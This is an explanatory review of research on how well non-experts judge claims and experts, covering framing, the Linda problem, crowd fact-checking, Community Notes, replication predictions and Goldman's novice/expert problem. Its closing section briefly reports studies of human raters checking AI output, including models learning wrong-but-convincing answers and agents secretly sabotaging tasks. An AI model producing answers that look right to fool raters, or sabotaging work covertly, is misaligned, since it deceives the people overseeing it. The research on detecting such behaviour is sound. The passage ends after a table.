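Successfully repeating an experiment with the same materials doesn't show that the effect occurs with others, as one of the *Commentaries and Rejoinder on Klein et al. (2014)* points out. Thousands of people answered the disease problem, and its wording affected their choices, but this doesn't show that wording has the same effect in other problems.

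### The dispute over Linda

The programme's most disputed problem is about a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the students had judged which description Linda resembled more.

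Gigerenzer rejected the norm behind this conclusion. Some statisticians define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases. By that definition, a single person has no probability of being a bank teller, so the students can't have broken the rules of probability. Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig also objected to the wording. In everyday English, "probable" can mean plausible, and someone who sees both options may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist.

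Gigerenzer also argued that people make the error much less often when the question uses natural frequencies. When Klaus Fiedler asked how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description, about two in ten participants made the error, compared with about nine in ten of those who judged probabilities.

Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that they had discovered the effect of frequencies themselves. In a problem about heart attacks in their 1983 paper, 65% of people made the error when asked for a percentage and 25% when asked for a number of people. They thought that counting helps people notice that one group contains the other, but doesn't show that people's intuitions were sound to begin with. When one group estimated the number of bank tellers and another the number of feminist bank tellers, so that nobody could compare the two, the estimate for feminist bank tellers was still higher.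 They had also tested one of the objections about wording, and 57% still made the error when the first option said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist. Gigerenzer answered that "representativeness", Kahneman and Tversky's name for judging by resemblance, was too vague to predict when people would make the error.

In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman tested some of their disagreements through an adversarial collaboration, in which they agreed on the experiments in advance and Barbara Mellers served as arbiter. The error appeared in frequency estimates with some wordings but not with others, and they still interpreted the results differently. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated part of this work with 1,032 people. They found the error for Linda but not for a second character, James, and found no sign that people were misreading the word "and".

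People do sometimes judge probability by resemblance, but how often they do it depends a great deal on the problem and how it is presented. For checking documents, Gigerenzer's objection to the norm matters less than his objection to the wording, because the dose in a medicine leaflet is right or wrong whatever probability means. The wording still matters because a reader who marks a flawed leaflet as "good" may have judged whether it was helpful rather than whether it was correct.

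### From the laboratory to real documents

An effect size in standard deviations compares the gap between two groups with how much people's answers vary. It doesn't measure how many answers are wrong, so a large effect in these experiments doesn't mean a large number of errors in ordinary reading. For example, people who find the scarf more generous than the coat haven't made a factual mistake.

Researchers also choose problems in which the shortcut and the norm give different answers, because other problems couldn't reveal a bias. Nobody knows what proportion of real documents are like this. If one in 20 were, and the choice of frame changed 30% of verdicts on those documents and none on the rest, framing would change 1.5% of verdicts overall.

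Some of these influences may only make a checker stricter or more lenient, as trying to explain something might. The Many Labs experiments didn't measure catch rates or false alarm rates, so they can't show whether anchors and frames also make people worse at telling sound documents from flawed ones.

Real documents could also mislead people more than the experiments do. The two versions of the disease problem contain the same information, but an author can choose a frame that leaves some of it out, as in the leaflet on hormone replacement therapy. An author can also put the best evidence first and avoid any comparison that would make it look weaker. The Many Labs projects tested such influences one at a time, so their results don't show what happens when someone combines them to persuade.

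## When do non-experts judge well?

In studies, non-experts often judged news stories, published findings and each other's arguments much better than the experiments on biases might suggest.

### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

The best-known evidence comes from fact-checking. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) got a set of articles from Facebook. Its algorithms had favoured articles that were popular, seemed likely to be misleading, or dealt with politics or health. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 of them, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers also hired 1,128 Americans online to rate 20 articles each, which took them about 36 seconds per article. Half saw only the headline and opening lines, and the other half also saw the publisher's web address.

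The three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles, and their accuracy ratings correlated 0.62 with each other on average. When laypeople knew the publisher, the average rating of eight of them, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66.

That comparison slightly overstates the crowd's performance, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings and so is easier to match. If the fact-checkers used the rating scale in similar ways, a correlation of 0.66 with their average implies a correlation of about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, slightly lower than the correlation between fact-checkers. That is still remarkable, since the crowd did no research.

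Allen and colleagues used the ratings of 26 laypeople to sort articles into true and not true. The crowd was right about 83% of the time when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% of the time when they weren't. Individuals often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well. Keeping only the half who knew more about politics roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers, but it didn't make a crowd of 26 significantly better.

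### Why a crowd can beat its members

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a competition at a fair to guess the weight of an ox. The guesses varied wildly, but their average was off by only a pound (Allen and Rand, 2021, *How the Wisdom of Crowds Could Fight Facebook's Fact-Checking Problem*). Some people guessed too high and others too low, so most of the error cancelled out.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, had worked out in 1785 when this happens with votes. Suppose three people judge whether a document is correct, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For an odd number *n* of judges who are each right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct majority is

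Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. If *p* is above one half, this approaches certainty as the crowd grows. If *p* is below one half, it approaches zero.

In the last column of the table, the judges' errors are not independent. Each judge is right 80% of the time on two thirds of documents but only 20% of the time on the rest, because those documents agree with a common misconception. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall.

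| Judges voting | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% overall, with a shared misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 63% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 67% |

When a shared misconception misleads judges on a third of the documents, no crowd can be more than 67% accurate, because adding votes only makes the wrong answer more certain on those documents. This can happen even if the judges never talk to or copy each other. For example, a hundred strangers may all believe that a golf ball stops because its stored force runs out.

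Political balance probably helped the crowds in the fact-checking study. If Democrats are too quick to believe some headlines and Republicans too quick to believe others, their errors partly cancel in a mixed crowd. But when a misconception about physics or survival rates is widely shared, no group makes the opposite error to offset it.

A committee, which combines several people's separate judgments of the same item by vote, can reject an item with less than a majority. Suppose each of 11 members catches 40% of flawed documents and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, independently of the others. A majority vote would catch only 25% of the flawed documents, though it would almost never flag a sound one. If three flags were enough to reject a document, the committee would catch 88% of the flawed documents and wrongly flag 9% of the sound ones. So people who miss most flaws can still be useful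 together, as long as they flag flawed documents more often than sound ones. But no voting rule will reveal a flaw that none of the members can see.

### Community Notes

In X's Community Notes programme, users of the social media platform write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. According to *Trust the crowd*, a study of crowdsourced corrections, YouTube, Meta and TikTok announced or began testing similar systems in 2024 and 2025.

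*Fact-check?* (2026) gives some idea of how well the system picks out false posts. It covers 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI chatbot, to check. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated inaccurate and 1.6% of those it rated accurate. Grok's ratings aren't a reliable standard of truth, and more than a third of the notes displayed on "accurate" posts added context or corrected details without disputing the main claim.

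As a catch rate, 7.0% is very low, but most of the misses happened because there was no note to vote on. About three quarters of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate had no note flagging them. When a post had at least one such note, X displayed one 27.5% of the time. The people in Allen's experiment had to rate whatever they were given, whereas users of X can ignore a post.

Non-experts seem to ignore claims that are difficult to check. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied about 2,250 posts about vaccines and asked 382 people how hard the claims would be to check. Posts with harder claims were less likely to get a public note. Wack and colleagues think that raters avoid the effort. Raters may also have tried to judge the claims and been unable to decide, in which case more effort wouldn't help.

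It is also unclear how much of the programme's success is due to non-experts. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) describes earlier research finding that notes often rely on the work of professional fact-checkers. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) found that posts received fewer reposts, likes and views after a note appeared. This effect makes accurate notes valuable, but a mistaken note might reduce a post's spread just as much.

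### Predicting which studies will replicate

In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict the results of 27 replications, including some from Many Labs 2. More than half of the participants were first-year students at the University of Amsterdam.

The researchers described each study in plain language. In one, people compared themselves with someone everyone liked and respected, and then reported lower well-being. Participants who read only the descriptions predicted correctly 59% of the time. Accuracy was 67% among those who also saw a verbal label such as "moderate evidence" and a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit the claimed effect than no effect.

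Since 14 of the 27 findings replicated, someone who always predicted success would have been right 52% of the time. The participants' agreement was more informative than their average accuracy. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, a summary by the same researchers, participants largely agreed that ten of the studies would replicate, and all but one, the study of well-being, did. They also largely agreed that four would fail, and all did. Participants were divided on the other 13, of which five replicated.

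People could do this partly because surprising findings are less reliable. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes the researchers' conclusion that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate. Anyone with some experience of other people can tell when a claim about them is surprising, but few people could do the same for a claim about proteins.

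Later studies were less encouraging. In Wang, Lei and colleagues' *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022), 405 online workers read the original abstracts and descriptions of methods from 89 psychology papers. They took the job seriously, and correctly reported the number of participants in a study 92% of the time. But for every one of the 89 findings, their average prediction was that it would probably replicate, and only 36 did. Their predictions also didn't distinguish the findings that replicated from those that didn't. They had more faith in papers they found easier to understand, although those papers were no more likely to replicate.

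*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compared beginners with people more experienced in evaluating research. Both groups discussed each claim with their peers before giving a final estimate. The table includes the score for always predicting whichever result turned out to be more common.

| What the judges saw | Right | Always predicting the more common result |
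|---|---|---|
| Plain descriptions of 27 findings | 59% | 52% |
| The same, with the strength of the evidence | 67% | 52% |
| Extracts from 89 psychology papers | 40% | 60% |
| 29 claims about COVID-19, beginners | 69% | 66% |
| 29 claims about COVID-19, experienced judges | 61% | 66% |

The studies used different findings and scored predictions differently, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. On the COVID-19 claims, neither group did clearly better than a person who always said yes, and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

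Wang and colleagues suggest that non-experts may need somebody to translate the papers for them, or that the look of a published paper may have impressed people. Their result could also reflect the choice of papers, which came from a project with a lower success rate whose results researchers had found harder to predict too. An experiment that showed the same findings both as original papers and as plain-language summaries could separate these explanations.

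### Judging other people's arguments

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argue that people look unreasonable in many experiments because they are tested alone. According to their argumentative theory, people evolved the ability to reason in order to exchange arguments. Someone trying to convince others looks for reasons that support her own side, and she can start with a weak one because listeners will object if it isn't good enough. Listeners have to be more careful, or they could easily be misled. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber describe people as "biased and lazy" when they produce reasons, but much more objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's.

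Group experiments provide the main evidence. About 10% to 20% of people solve Wason's card puzzle alone, but in a 1998 study 70% to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups. The groups might have just followed their most confident member. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) therefore tried to separate the effect of confidence from that of the quality of the arguments.

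In a first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered problems such as the bat-and-ball problem, then read a written argument from an earlier participant. Students changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases when they had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, but in none of 35 cases when they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

In another puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Among 166 people who had said this, 39% changed their minds after reading the argument for yes, and the confident ones were as likely to do so as the others.

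A further test showed that people weren't just responding to a persuasive tone. Trouche and colleagues kept the arguments the same but changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which made "impossible to tell" the correct answer. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly switched. With the original question, 21 of 50 people who had answered "impossible to tell" switched.

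Students who discussed the original puzzle in groups improved from 22% correct to 63%. In all 11 groups where at least one member had started with the right answer, the whole group adopted it, even when that person wasn't the most confident. If 11 people voted independently, each with a 22% chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 2% of the time. Discussion makes people's final answers less independent, which is bad for a vote, but it lets one person who has understood a problem explain it to the rest. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that a surprising correct answer spread through large groups when people could argue for it, but hardly at all when they could only see each other's answers.

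### Objections to the argumentative theory

These results don't establish why reasoning evolved. Recognizing a solution is often easier than finding one, as with sudoku, so people might judge arguments better than they produce them even if reasoning evolved for another purpose.

People sometimes judge others' arguments badly too. Students in Evans's experiments on belief bias judged syllogisms they hadn't written, yet still accepted many invalid ones with believable conclusions. Mercier and Sperber can reply that listeners are most demanding when they disagree. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* similarly concludes that discussion helps when people share a goal but disagree about something. This makes the theory easier to reconcile with the evidence, but a man who already believes that screening saves lives still has little protection against bad arguments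 for it.

People also sometimes adopt a more confident partner's answer when it is wrong. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, seven of 12 pairs ended up with the wrong answer. In their own experiment with ten-year-olds, 14 of 15 groups settled on the right answer on two of the problems, but only eight of 13 did on a third.

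Discussion can make answers worse when people lack the necessary concepts. Trouche and colleagues describe another study in which groups of 13-year-olds did worse after discussing a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed. They point out that the arguments for the wrong answer may have been quite sensible given what the children knew. They also mention base-rate problems, like the mammogram question, where arguments for the standard answer were no more convincing than arguments against it. Outside the laboratory, political discussion sometimes brings people's views closer together and sometimes pushes them further apart.

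### How people filter what they hear

Sperber, Mercier and several colleagues proposed in 2010 that people have a set of abilities for deciding what to believe, which they called epistemic vigilance. Speakers can gain by misleading listeners, so they would exploit anyone who believed everything, but there would be no point in listening if people believed nothing. In their account, people therefore check both the source and the content, considering whether the speaker is competent and honest and whether the claim fits what they already believe.

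A content check helped Hoogeveen's participants doubt surprising findings, but the same check can make people reject surprising truths. Arguments can help here, because a listener who wouldn't accept a conclusion on trust may accept it after following the reasons. The people who changed their answer about Paul and Linda did this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites experiments in which even very young children were more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones.

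Vigilance doesn't stop repetition from making claims seem truer, and it is only as reliable as the beliefs people check claims against. Students who watched the incorrect physics video had no reason to object to an explanation that matched their intuitions. Even people who are generally hard to fool can accept a particular falsehood almost unanimously.

### From headlines to technical documents

The people in Allen's study read a headline and a few lines, and those in Hoogeveen's read a short description. Both groups could keep the whole claim in mind, and they knew something about politics or about other people. A reader of a long technical report may understand only a few paragraphs and have no opinion about the rest. Committee members who each read a different part may all miss a contradiction between parts. Even if they all read everything, they may miss the same errors because they lack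 the same training.

None of these experiments depended on telling people whether each answer was right, so feedback during the task doesn't explain the successes. But people have had years of practice judging news and each other, and they found out about some of their mistakes. By contrast, a patient may never find out whether a leaflet about screening misled him.

Discussion is more promising than voting when one person can spot an error and show it to the others. The flaw in the prostate leaflet is this kind of error, because lead-time bias is easy to follow once somebody explains it. Suppose one person in 20 already knows about it. A group of five strangers would include at least one such person about 23% of the time, and a group of 20 about 64% of the time. In a discussion, that person might well persuade the others, who would otherwise outvote them.

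A flaw in a clinical trial's statistical model could be much harder to demonstrate. The person who noticed it might first have to teach the others what the model assumes. If she didn't have time, they would have to decide whether to take her word for it.

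## Can a non-expert tell which expert to trust?

Suppose the man with the prostate leaflet shows it to two doctors. One tells him to have the test because screening saves lives, and the other says the leaflet's figures don't show that it does. Both have medical degrees, and he doesn't know enough about cancer to tell which is right.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a non-expert can have good grounds for believing one of two disagreeing experts over the other without becoming an expert himself. Socrates raises a similar question in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Scientists can judge each other partly by comparing each other's answers with their own. A novice, Goldman's word for a non-expert, has no answers of his own that he trusts, so he needs other evidence.

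### Is it rational to rely on experts?

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that people can have good reasons to believe a claim without having any evidence for it. For example, a woman may believe that smoking causes lung cancer because she has good reason to think that researchers have done the necessary work. She has evidence about the researchers but relies on them for the evidence about smoking. If a belief were rational only when people had their own evidence for it, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society discovered more.

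Experts rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concludes that a layperson may raise objections but should let the experts judge them, even if an objection still seems good to him afterwards. The main exception is when he has reason to think that an expert is biased or dishonest. If the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks the layperson must suspend judgment or choose on a non-rational basis. Goldman thinks novices can sometimes choose rationally between disagreeing experts.

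### Following an argument or judging the arguer

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. Some esoteric statements contain terms the novice doesn't know. Others are easy to understand but impossible for a novice to check, such as a claim about how many deaths a screening programme prevents.

Experts argue largely from esoteric statements, which a novice can't check, and he also has trouble judging how well these support the conclusion. He therefore seldom has what Goldman calls direct justification, which means accepting a conclusion because he has followed the argument for it. But how the experts argue may help him judge which one knows more. Suppose two doctors disagree, and one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. The novice can't tell whether the answers are right, but the best explanation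 for the difference may be that the first doctor knows more. That would give him what Goldman calls indirect justification for accepting the first doctor's conclusion.

For the prostate leaflet, direct justification may be possible. If the sceptical doctor explains lead-time bias, the man can see the leaflet's mistake himself and doesn't have to decide which doctor to trust on that point.

Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use when he can't follow the experts' arguments: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, how people who assess experts rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

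How someone argues may be the easiest of these signs to observe and imitate. Goldman himself warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to come across better than a real expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. A novice can notice that an answer is quick, but would need to know the subject to judge whether it is good.

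Grundmann gives an example from German television in a chapter also called *Experts*. In January 2019, two professors debated whether nitrogen oxides from traffic are harmful at around the European limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, argued that if they were, smokers would die within months because they inhale far higher concentrations. He was quick, and his argument appealed to common sense. The epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann answered awkwardly, with numbers and references to many studies.

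Grundmann says the debate left the audience baffled, but that a quick look at Wikipedia would have helped. Wichmann did research on nitrogen oxides and held the view of most scientists in the field, while Köhler ran a hospital and had never studied the subject. The example shows how a debate can mislead, but it isn't an experiment, and Grundmann identifies the better expert using the same signs he recommends, so it isn't independent evidence that those signs work.

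### When does another expert's agreement count?

A novice could ask more doctors and go with the majority. Goldman argues that this works only if the additional doctors are at least partly independent of those the novice has already heard.

Suppose the man thinks a medical claim is equally likely to be true or false. Doctor X accepts 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. If X accepts this one, the odds that it is true rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second doctor, Y, also accepts it, he should multiply the odds by this ratio:

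P(Y accepts it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y accepts it, given that X does and it is false)

The table shows the result for four kinds of second doctor.

| How Y forms her view | Y agrees with X if the claim is true | Y agrees with X if it is false | Chance the claim is true once both accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies X | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Goes along with X 40% of the time, whether or not X is right | 40% | 40% | 80% |
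| Checks X's reasoning and catches half of X's mistakes | 100% | 50% | 89% |
| Judges independently and as accurately as X | 80% | 20% | 94% |

In the first two rows, Y's agreement adds no evidence, however reliable X is, and a hundred more doctors like Y would add none either. In the third row, Y depends heavily on X, but her agreement is still some evidence because she might have caught a mistake by X.

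To use agreement as evidence, a novice has to know something about how the experts formed their views. Goldman thinks it's often reasonable to presume that scientists are partly independent, because they criticize each other's work. But if the experts are divided, the smaller group may be more reliable and more independent, and so deserve more weight. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't be inclined to think a novice should believe the creationists.

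Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. But he thinks there is some truth behind Goldman's principle, and he explains it using economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and the later ones follow the earlier ones instead of using their own information.

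The philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes a different objection, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates with a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad first checked the answer, or considered whether Beth was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If he would have copied any answer, he is being irrational, and Lackey thinks this is reason enough to ignore him. We don't need a special rule about dependent opinions in either case.

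Barnett thinks further agreement is worthless if we could have been certain of it in advance, even when nobody copies anyone. In his example, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by how it struts, and one woman judges it by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If she says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the two answers are equally likely to be right. The millions count for no more than one person, because anyone who knew one of their answers could have predicted the rest.

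Most of the gynaecologists in Gigerenzer's study seem to have misinterpreted a positive mammogram in the same way. A patient who consulted five of them might hear roughly the same wrong answer from most of them and become more confident in it each time. She would have to know that they shared a faulty method to discount their agreement.

Scientists also have good reasons to depend on each other. Levy points out that a biologist relies on the theory of evolution without special expertise in it. People who reject the consensus on climate change often call it groupthink. A novice would need detailed knowledge of the field to tell whether scientists defer to each other too much.

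### Credentials and interests

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that ordinary citizens with internet access can judge whom to believe about climate change. As Levy describes it, her ranking puts people with doctorates above those with master's degrees, active researchers above people who only have doctorates, and winners of major grants and awards higher still. She also lists warning signs, including fraud, misrepresenting opponents and avoiding peer review.

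A novice can look up a degree in a minute, but to interpret it they have to know which institutions have high standards and whether the degree is in the right field. Köhler had a professor's title and had written a textbook on lung medicine, which may have seemed close enough to the subject of the debate. Credentials also reflect past achievements, so they don't guarantee that an expert is still reliable. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, who became famous as a virologist and later denied that HIV causes AIDS.

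A whole profession may have impressive credentials but little ability. Goldman cites a book in which Dawes, who compared simple formulas with human judges, argues that this is true of much of the mental health profession.

It is hard for an individual to fake a doctorate from a famous university, but an organized campaign can recruit people with real distinctions. Levy describes how campaigns against mainstream science have recruited people such as Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and set up their own institutions and prizes. A novice who checks credentials in such a dispute will find good ones on both sides.

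Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organizations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This doesn't show that any particular company-funded study was wrong, since companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs. But 95% of company-funded studies avoided an unfavourable conclusion, so a reader learns little about a drug when one of them does.

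Goldman thinks a novice with no other evidence should prefer the unbiased expert if only one expert has a clear bias. But often both have something to gain. Climate sceptics may take money from industry, but climate scientists need grants and want prestige. Most people would say these aren't equally corrupting, but Levy thinks it takes expertise to show why. The tobacco industry, for example, funded research on real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. A novice who read one of those studies might find nothing wrong with it. A bias that a whole field shares is even harder to detect, because there may be no unbiased expert to compare with.

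### The eclipse and other track records

Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. A novice who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given may be able to check it later, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (novices can judge it too) at another. In 2000, few people could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up.

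If an astronomer repeatedly makes such predictions and they come true, a novice can infer that she knows something he doesn't, even if he never learns how she does it. Similarly, he may not know why an air conditioner has stopped, but he can tell whether it runs after an engineer has worked on it.

Guessing is a more plausible explanation for success on yes-or-no predictions than on questions with many possible answers. Someone who makes ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting them all right, but if 1,000 people do this, there is a 62% chance that at least one will. To judge whether a forecaster's perfect record reflects skill, a non-expert therefore needs to know how many other forecasters there were.

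One person's track record can also justify trust in others who don't have one yet. If an astronomer has proved herself, it is reasonable to think the people she trained are competent too, and to listen when she says who else is. The inference gets weaker with each step away from her. If each step leads to a real expert 90% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent, three steps do so about 73% of the time.

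Many experts don't make predictions that a novice can check. Grundmann gives history, mathematics and philosophy as examples. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if only its experts can recognize other experts and it isn't connected to any field with a test that outsiders can use. He doesn't think people are helpless in such fields, but warns that someone with poor judgment may choose bad experts, whose teaching then makes that judgment worse.

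Even when the results are visible, the novice may not know how to interpret them. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. The owner can tell that the new brakes work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

Doctors' records on screening would be even harder to judge. If the man asked both doctors how long their patients with prostate cancer live after diagnosis, he would be judging them by the same misleading statistic that is in the leaflet.

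### Do people use these signs?

Goldman and Anderson mostly describe what people should do. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, write that there is no systematic empirical account of how novices choose which experts to trust. They turn instead to a review of how people assess messages in general, written by Hugo Mercier, who co-developed the argumentative theory.

In Mercier's account, people use signs similar to Goldman's. They are more likely to believe someone who has been right before, had good access to the information, seems to have made an effort to be helpful, or agrees with the majority.

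Some experiments in earlier sections tested individual signs. After failing to explain an economic issue, people in Meyers's experiments gave more weight to a consensus among economists than to one among the public. The mock jurors in New Jersey sometimes relied on credentials. But many students in Bonn counted repeated information more than once. People may therefore be worst at taking independence into account, although those students were estimating quantities, not choosing between experts.

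The jurors' experiment couldn't show whether relying on credentials led people to the right answer. A better test would measure how often people picked the expert who was right from pairs of real experts who disagreed about a question researchers have since settled. It could also include impostors trained to display the recommended signs, to find out which signs are hardest to fake.

### Should philosophers give up on the problem?

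Levy agrees that all five of Goldman's signs indicate expertise and that people use them. But he thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve Goldman's problem, because novices need expertise to apply the signs in the disputes where they most need help.

Levy's title refers to "epistemic trespassing", in which experts rule on questions outside their own field. Philosophers generally regard trespassers as unreliable. Levy argues that novices are in at least as bad a position when they decide whether a scientific consensus is independent enough, or whether a source of funding has distorted the results, because these are questions about a field in which they aren't trained.

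Levy thinks the signs only help people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust the people who work there, while someone who trusts other institutions will just as sensibly trust different people. If climate sceptics checked credentials more carefully, they might only become more confident in the experts they already believe.

This argument is convincing for long-running public disputes, but those are unusually hard cases. Levy says that when track records are easy to read, people have usually already used them to settle the dispute. So the signs may work well for choosing a plumber or recognizing an obvious quack, even if they can't settle an argument between two professors.

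A novice also doesn't need to prove that a consensus is fully independent before giving it any weight. In the table above, a second doctor who catches only half of the first one's mistakes still raises the chance that the claim is true from 80% to 89%. A critic who says that scientists influence each other has given a reason to lower that figure, but to prove their agreement worthless, he would have to show that they would have agreed just as readily if the claim were false. Levy could reply that the novice doesn't know how often the second doctor catches mistakes, and that the novice's estimate may depend on whom he already trusts.

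Grundmann suggests that laypeople start by trusting science as an institution that selects competent people, and then follow the consensus among them. They should withdraw that trust if they learn that the institution has broken down, as biology did in the Soviet Union under Trofim Lysenko, whose rejection of genetics became official doctrine. This requires much less knowledge than judging each dispute, but it gives people who already distrust scientific institutions no reason to trust them.

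### How far does judging the source help?

A non-expert who judges the source asks about people and institutions instead of the subject itself. This often works better, because most adults know something about motives, reputations and how professions work. One piece of knowledge, such as which medical bodies are reliable, can also help with thousands of claims. As Hardwig points out, even a lesser expert's opinion is usually better than a layperson's own.

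Relying on experts' credentials and agreement helps least when the experts share a mistake, because both then lead the novice to the wrong answer. It also helps little if the novice asks the wrong kind of expert. The man with the leaflet may do this unless someone tells him that the dispute is about statistics.

The man can still ask each doctor what evidence would show that the other was right. If one doctor tells him to compare death rates and explains why, the man may be able to judge that part of the argument himself. If neither doctor can explain the disagreement in terms he understands, he has to rely on institutions he already trusts.

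Levy would rather change what novices encounter than teach them to choose better. He compares the problem to trade in growing cities, where buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller. Governments and trade associations developed ways to vouch for goods and for people's credit. He wants similar arrangements for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and real experts are easier to find than charlatans. He accepts that these arrangements would be hard to set up without giving too much power to whoever runs them.

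## How well do non-experts check the output of AI systems?

Someone who can't decide which of two doctors to believe may ask an AI system instead. But the signs Goldman recommends for choosing between experts are hard to apply to a chatbot. It has no degree to look up, it answers almost any question fluently, and most users never find out which of its answers were wrong.

The companies that build these systems rely on similar judgments. In a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that would get high ratings. If raters overlook an error, they may reward the model for it, and it may learn to give wrong answers that look right. People also rate finished systems to test them.

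### Confident wording and plausible references

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in a more or less assertive tone and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers were more likely to miss factual errors in the more assertive answers.

References can hide errors too, as they did for the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure*. These evaluators relied more on how well-formed an answer was when the tasks became denser, as persuasion theories predict.

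### People and models make different mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of human checkers, with 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. In some datasets, people had to decide whether a model had lied, whether a plan for a robot was dangerous, or whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task. Others contained factual questions, reasoning problems and questions about different cultures.

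At least three people judged each item without help, and Shi and colleagues took the most common answer as the committee's verdict. The committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. The table shows how often, per 1,000 items, the committees and Claude were right about the same items.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
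| Committee right | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Committee wrong | 155 | 220 | 375 |
| Total | 653 | 347 | 1,000 |

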